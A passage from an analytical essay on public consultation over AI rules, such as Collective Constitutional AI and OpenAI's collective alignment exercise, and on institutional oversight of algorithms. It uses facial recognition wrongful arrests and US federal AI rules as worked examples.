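| Moral Machine | 2.3 million website visitors | Chose who would die in a crash | Nobody, as it was a research survey | None built in |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 American adults | Wrote and voted on rules | The researchers for the test model, Anthropic for Claude | One added principle |
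| Collective alignment | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked and discussed answers | OpenAI's internal reviewers | Some changes to the written rules |

The last column does not show how many people noticed a difference. OpenAI announced changes to a document, and it acknowledges that it can learn whether these changes and the resulting behaviour are what participants wanted only by asking people again. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in such public feedback.

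### Whether the public knows enough

In the 1920s, the American journalist Walter Lippmann warned against relying on public opinion for policies that require expertise. Nobody can be well informed about every question, and even an expert in medicine may know little about monetary policy. Lippmann thought the public should instead check how the powerful use their power, after disagreeing experts and journalists have explained the issues.

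Rahwan accepts much of this but replies that the public also shapes a society's values. Experts can tell people that exercise improves health or that recycling protects the environment, but they can't dictate how much people should care about either. This reply works for broad questions, such as whether a car should protect passengers more than pedestrians, but it isn't enough to choose a specific setting. Many people might accept slightly more risk for pedestrians but not five times as much, and they can't choose sensibly without the figures.

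The exercises so far have given participants little time or information for such choices. If a vote on Polis takes ten seconds, 38 votes take just over six minutes. That is enough time to agree that an AI should be unbiased, but not to work out what an unbiased answer about abortion would contain. In OpenAI's survey, for instance, people judged sexual content without having to weigh children's safety. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour and letting them discuss the rules, as members of a citizens' assembly do. Such discussion takes much longer, so an organiser with a fixed budget would have to invite fewer people.

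### Whether majorities would rule

A vote on values can let a majority impose its preferences on everyone else. Huang and colleagues tried to prevent this with a measure called *group-aware consensus*. Software first sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they voted. For each statement $s$, it then estimates the probability that a member of each group $g$ agrees, and multiplies these probabilities:

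$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

Suppose one group has 800 members and the other 200. If 95% of the large group and 30% of the small one agree with a statement, 82% of all participants support it. But its score is 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29. The cut-off in the experiment was 0.723, so the constitution would not include this statement.

The measure protects only minorities that vote alike on many statements. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 participants use wheelchairs and are spread evenly across the two groups. If all 20 reject a statement and everyone else accepts it, the statement still scores 0.96, equal to the highest score in the experiment. The result also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 and qualifies if there are two groups, but scores 0.59 and fails if there are five.

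A larger problem with looking for consensus is that it leaves unsettled the trade-offs Rahwan wanted society to settle. The method drops statements on which people disagree and keeps those that nearly everyone likes, but two popular principles can still conflict, for example when an honest answer would be unkind. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such conflicts to the model, so the rest of its training influenced which of the public's values took priority.

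Another way to restrain majorities is to protect some rights from being overridden by a vote. In 2017 a German ethics commission said that self-driving cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age when an accident is unavoidable. This conflicts with the strong preference for sparing the young among respondents to the Moral Machine survey. Awad and colleagues don't think governments have to follow the survey. But a government that goes against it should be ready to explain why, and to face public anger when a car kills a child. Officials can use a survey in this way to see which decisions they will have to defend, even if they never adopt the majority's view.

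### Who gets asked, and about what

None of these exercises asked everyone the systems affect. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family and friends, because trials without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023, 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter may have removed a large minority. OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

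Huang and colleagues reply that there is no universal public, so the organisers of each exercise should say which public they asked. Naming the public is honest, but it doesn't settle whose views should count for a model used worldwide. Some people, such as a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car, never use a system but are still affected by it. A bank that surveyed its customers about fair lending would miss the people it had refused loans.

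Organisers also influence the result by choosing what participants are asked. OpenAI selected the prompts in advance. The moderators of the American experiment removed the statement that an AI should report illegal activity, because a constitution alone could not enable a chatbot to do that. This was reasonable at the time, but an agent with access to email could now report a crime, and people may have strong views on whether it should.

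### Consultation without power

In both company exercises, the company decided what to do with the answers. One reason is that OpenAI's reviewers considered risks that participants could not see in individual prompts, such as whether a more permissive rule would enable manipulation on a massive scale. Another is that companies have to answer for what their models do. OpenAI published its data and the changes it had considered, so outsiders can see some of what it turned down.

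These are good reasons for a veto, but they don't require the company to control every other step. OpenAI lists legitimacy among its concerns, because people may find it hard to follow a process with so many automated parts. It also didn't check its final proposals with the participants, who might have objected to how the company had interpreted their views.

By the standard of Rahwan's comparison with democracy, these exercises fall well short of a social contract because the public cannot replace the people who write the Model Spec or Claude's constitution. People can stop using the product, but that doesn't help a loan applicant whose bank chose the software. A company could give a panel real power over a limited question by promising in advance to adopt its answer unless the company publishes a specific legal or safety reason not to. It could then ask the same panel whether the new rule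 matches what its members meant. Legislators can go further and require public approval before a government agency uses an algorithm, as Green proposes.

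## Moving oversight from the individual to institutions

In 2022, Green proposed *institutional oversight*, which would review whether and how an agency may use an algorithm instead of relying on a person to judge each result. Public approval is half of this plan. Two proposals from 2023 also remove some of the burden from the individual reviewer. Laux designs oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or self-interested, and Crootof and colleagues would regulate the person, the machine and the organisation together.

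An arrest in New York shows how differently the three would work. In April 2025, police investigating public lewdness in Manhattan used facial recognition and arrested Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall. He says the man they wanted was 5 feet 6, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. The police already had a human check, by a supervisor, but CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), from a company that sells face recognition software, reports that about 8,700 of some 26,000 searches skipped it. Even a careful supervisor comparing two faces could not have seen the eight-inch difference in height.

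### Permission before use

Under Green's plan, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must first justify it in a written report. Some uses cross a "red line" and are forbidden however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the agency must consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests, which are stricter when the stakes are higher, and outsiders can inspect its code and data.

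| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mostly decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must also show that the planned oversight works. Green would presume that it doesn't until tests show otherwise. Developers would first test the arrangement with lay people, which is quick and cheap, and then with practitioners in a laboratory. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring its staff after adoption. In New York that plan would matter more than the laboratory tests, because supervisors in an experiment would probably carry out every check they were asked to.

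The public or an elected body must then approve the report. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires a department that wants new surveillance technology to publish a report on the technology's uses, effects and governance. The city council discusses the report at an open meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the procedure used for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it addressed them in its final decision. This is weaker than the Cambridge model because the agency still makes the decision, although courts can check whether it took the comments seriously.

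Green thinks police facial recognition should be rejected before it reaches a vote. After a false match led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the city's police chief blamed a bad investigation and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Green's view, those most responsible were the police leaders and companies that introduced the system, despite much opposition, in the US city with the largest share of Black residents.

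A rule that a facial recognition match alone never justifies an arrest might be enough to address false arrests. Green's better argument for a ban is that even a perfectly accurate system would make mass surveillance easier, and that good human review would make the system harder to oppose. But a ban is hard to reconcile with his case for democratic approval, since it would stop a city from approving facial recognition even if its residents wanted it.

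### Planning for overseers who fail

Laux borrows an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democracies because democracies institutionalise distrust. Elections, limited terms and independent courts all assume that officials may abuse their power. Laux applies the same distrust to the people who oversee AI. *First-degree* overseers, such as the supervisor in New York, take part in a decision, while *second-degree* overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, correct it afterwards. Both may lack the necessary skill or have a reason to do the job badly.

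He proposes six principles, mainly for public bodies. Applied to the New York police, they might mean the following:

- *Justification*: the police show, preferably with tests like Green's, that their reviewers are competent.
- *Periodical mandates*: auditors rotate, so they don't have to please the police to get the next contract.
- *Collective decisions*: several people judge each match.
- *Limited competence of institutions*: no single oversight body has all the power, and each can check the others.
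- *Justiciability and accountability*: people can complain, appeal or sue when oversight fails.
- *Transparency*: the police publish how their reviewers work and how often they are wrong.

These principles can conflict. For example, an auditor who has to leave after two years takes her experience with her. Laux expects the six principles to deal better with bad incentives than with lack of skill, and he warns that groups can amplify their members' errors.

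He also criticises the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches. Two people are almost always too few for their errors to cancel out, so he would add a third if the aim is better judgement. Whether this helps depends on how the three decide. Suppose 960 of 1,000 matches are wrong, the same 96% share as in Detroit, and each reviewer independently rejects 90% of the wrong matches and confirms 90% of the 40 right ones.

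| Who must confirm a match | Wrong matches confirmed | Right matches confirmed | Share of confirmed matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 96 | 36 | 73% |
| Both of two reviewers | 10 | 32 | 23% |
| Any two of three reviewers | 27 | 39 | 41% |
| All three reviewers | 1 | 29 | 3% |

With one fairly good reviewer, nearly three quarters of the confirmed matches police receive would still be wrong. A majority vote among three reviewers would find more of the right people than requiring two reviewers to agree, but it would also confirm almost three times as many wrong matches. That may be acceptable if a confirmed match only leads to further enquiries, but not if it leads straight to an arrest. The real figures would be worse because reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent.

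### Lessons from trains, reactors and medical devices

Once lawmakers have decided what role the person should play, Crootof and colleagues want them to study the setting and regulate the whole system, using as models three American industries where failures can kill people.

Railway rules are the most detailed. They cover systems such as those that stop a train automatically to prevent an accident. Designers must keep the operator actively involved for at least thirty minutes at a time, give her enough warning before she has to act, and tell her what the system has done and why. Urgent information belongs in the centre of her view and less urgent information at the lower right. A display may use no more than seven colours. Companies must also write down their assumptions about how people will perform and later compare them with experience.

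The rules for nuclear reactors are short, and the detail is in guidance. Since the Three Mile Island accident, certain applicants for a construction permit have had to submit a control room design based on the latest research into how people work with machines. The regulator can refuse a licence, and its guidelines for reviewing such designs run to 563 pages.

Medical devices vary more, so the guidance on them is more general. Makers of certain devices must test whether the intended users can operate them effectively. They have to consider where people will use a device, since a screen that is easy to read in an office may be useless in a dark room or a moving ambulance.

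Crootof and colleagues draw lessons from these industries about design, people and organisations. A system should fail safely and record what happened. Staff need training they can apply under pressure. Employers should plan for breakdowns and avoid giving anyone conflicting goals, such as safety and low cost. Crootof and colleagues call the three regimes successful, but they describe the rules without measuring how many accidents the rules prevented.

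The railway rule on assumptions would have required the New York police to write down that a supervisor checks every match. Their own records would then have shown that this was false a third of the time. The software could also withhold a suspect's name until the supervisor has checked the match.

A regulator of the whole system would look beyond the supervisor to the software and procedures. In November 2026, British police inspectors reported that some investigators did not know a facial recognition match was only a lead, and some made too few further enquiries before acting. Users had also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026). Software can reject such pictures, and a form can require a second piece of evidence before an arrest. Police in Florida made the same mistake of treating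 possible matches as sufficient grounds for an arrest, according to McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026).

Crootof and colleagues objected that the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act divided duties between providers and users, leaving nobody responsible for the whole system. The final Act kept this division. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, find no provisions on organisational oversight in the final Act. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias.

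### One search under three sets of rules

Crootof and colleagues also use facial recognition as an example. They start with a regulator who has already chosen to put a human in the loop and ask what else she would need, such as a minimum accuracy for the software, trained reviewers with secure jobs, and regular audits. They do not claim that a human in the loop is the right safeguard for facial recognition. The table applies all three proposals to Williams's case.

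| | Green | Laux | Crootof and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the police search? | No, because of the red line | Yes, if they can justify their oversight | Yes, if the whole system meets the regulator's standards |
| What stops a false match? | There is no match to stop | Several reviewers, with auditors behind them | Better software, trained reviewers and a rule on further evidence |
| Who answers for a failure? | The leaders who adopted the system | The reviewers, and the auditors who missed the problem | Whoever is responsible for the part that failed |
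| What happens to Williams? | No match leads the police to him | The police may still arrest him, but he can challenge the reviewers' work | The police compare his height with the description and probably leave him alone |

For this arrest, system regulation is the most direct remedy, because the police failed to make an ordinary enquiry after the search. Laux's principles would help more if the police had a reason to skip that step, for instance because their managers counted arrests. Of the three proposals, only Green's makes anyone ask whether the police should be able to search for a face at all.

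The order depends on the case. Michigan's benefit fraud software, which wrongly accused most of the people it charged without human review, would probably have failed Green's first test of trustworthiness. Rejecting it would not have required a red line, and would have been better than improving the reviewers or screens.

### What American agencies have adopted

The closest current practice to Green's plan is an April 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that sets rules for federal agencies. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Federal police use of facial recognition to identify suspects is high-impact by default. An agency can't avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer, because AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

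Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its expected benefits and possible harms. Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, offer people a timely human review and an appeal. It must stop using any system that does not comply.

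This covers much of Green's first stage, but the memorandum does not specifically require agencies to test whether overseers catch errors. In place of his second stage, it requires only that agencies let the public give feedback, where appropriate, and nobody outside the agency has to approve anything. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously hinder critical work, and small, short pilots are exempt.

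Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 of them about their compliance. Waivers were rare. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the required entries for 90 high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them from the rules. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security had not published updated lists.

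The rules therefore had some effect on which systems agencies ran. FedScoop's survey does not show whether fewer people received wrong decisions, and a relabelled system may be harmless. The two relabelled systems at the Department of Energy were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant.

The rules did not stop the use of Mobile Fortify, one of the most controversial systems, which immigration officers use to photograph people and identify them by their faces. FedScoop reported that the immigration enforcement agency ICE was already using the app while still working on the impact assessment and the plan for monitoring harm. According to Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn’t Do What DHS Says*, the OMB guidance came before the app's deployment, so the agency could have done this work first. A coalition letter published by EPIC (2025), a privacy group, says ICE never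 did a privacy assessment specifically for the app, although a preliminary analysis had called for one.

Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are adopting similar systems, with inventories, impact assessments and central supervision of government AI, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). Spatola considers this real progress, but warns that human oversight can still become "procedural theater". In his own research, people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers got worse at noticing even obvious mistakes. The pre-adoption test Green proposes would miss this decline unless the agency repeated it after months of use.

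### Delay, capture and paperwork

Institutional review takes time, and delaying a good system may harm people. Suppose a review takes six months, and a good benefits system would prevent wrong decisions for 50 people a month. The delay would leave 300 people with wrong decisions. A bad system might harm 200 people a month for two years before anyone stopped it, or 4,800 people in total. If the review catches every bad system, it is worthwhile as long as more than one proposal in 17 is bad. If it catches only half of them, it is worthwhile as long as more than about one in nine is bad.

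The calculation supports careful review of systems that can do great harm, but not of every office tool. Green therefore limits his plan to high-stakes uses. Crootof and colleagues concede that rules as heavy as those for railways are not always worth the cost, and that an audit or a right to appeal may work better than a well-regulated human in the loop. The industries they use as models also have clear failures that everyone recognizes, such as train crashes, while most users of AI lack that agreement. Laux warns that a written justification can create an illusion of certainty where people disagree about what is fair.

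Reviewers may also become too close to the people they review. Under the OMB memorandum, the reviewer works for the agency and may share a boss with the official who wants the system. Outside auditors have a similar problem if the organisation they audit decides whether to rehire them. Rotation reduces this problem, but Laux's suggestion that oversight providers compete could make it worse, since an agency free to choose might pick the most lenient. A public body should therefore assign the auditors. An elected council is more independent of the police, but its majority may readily accept surveillance that mostly affects a minority.

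The most common objection is that institutions will produce documents without making AI systems safer. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but the agency's published list showed that the independent review was unfinished. FedScoop also reported that a translation tool had been in use for immigration interviews for a year before ICE changed its public entry from not yet deployed to deployed, with a start date of June 2025. Even complete paperwork can leave gaps. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government, found that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified.

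But reporters could catch NASA's contradiction only because the agency had to publish its list. Paperwork is useful if outsiders can read it and someone has to act on it. The federal rules do fairly well at making the paperwork public but poorly at ensuring that someone acts on it, because each agency largely judges its own compliance.

### The person facing a wrong decision

System regulation makes mistakes rarer but does little for someone the police have already arrested because of one. Green's two stages take place before an agency adopts an algorithm and include no appeal for individuals. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years.

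Supporters of institutional review can reply that a single reviewer did not protect these people either, and that preventing an arrest is better than apologising for it. Laux also includes rights to complain and sue. These rights depend on the other principles, because Williams could hardly challenge a review without knowing who had compared the faces, what they had seen and whether the check had taken place.

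The OMB memorandum also provides for appeals, but only "when appropriate", and agencies apply this unevenly. FedScoop found that the State Department's updated list included no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. An agency that moves oversight to committees and auditors still needs someone on staff who can quickly review one person's case and reverse the decision.
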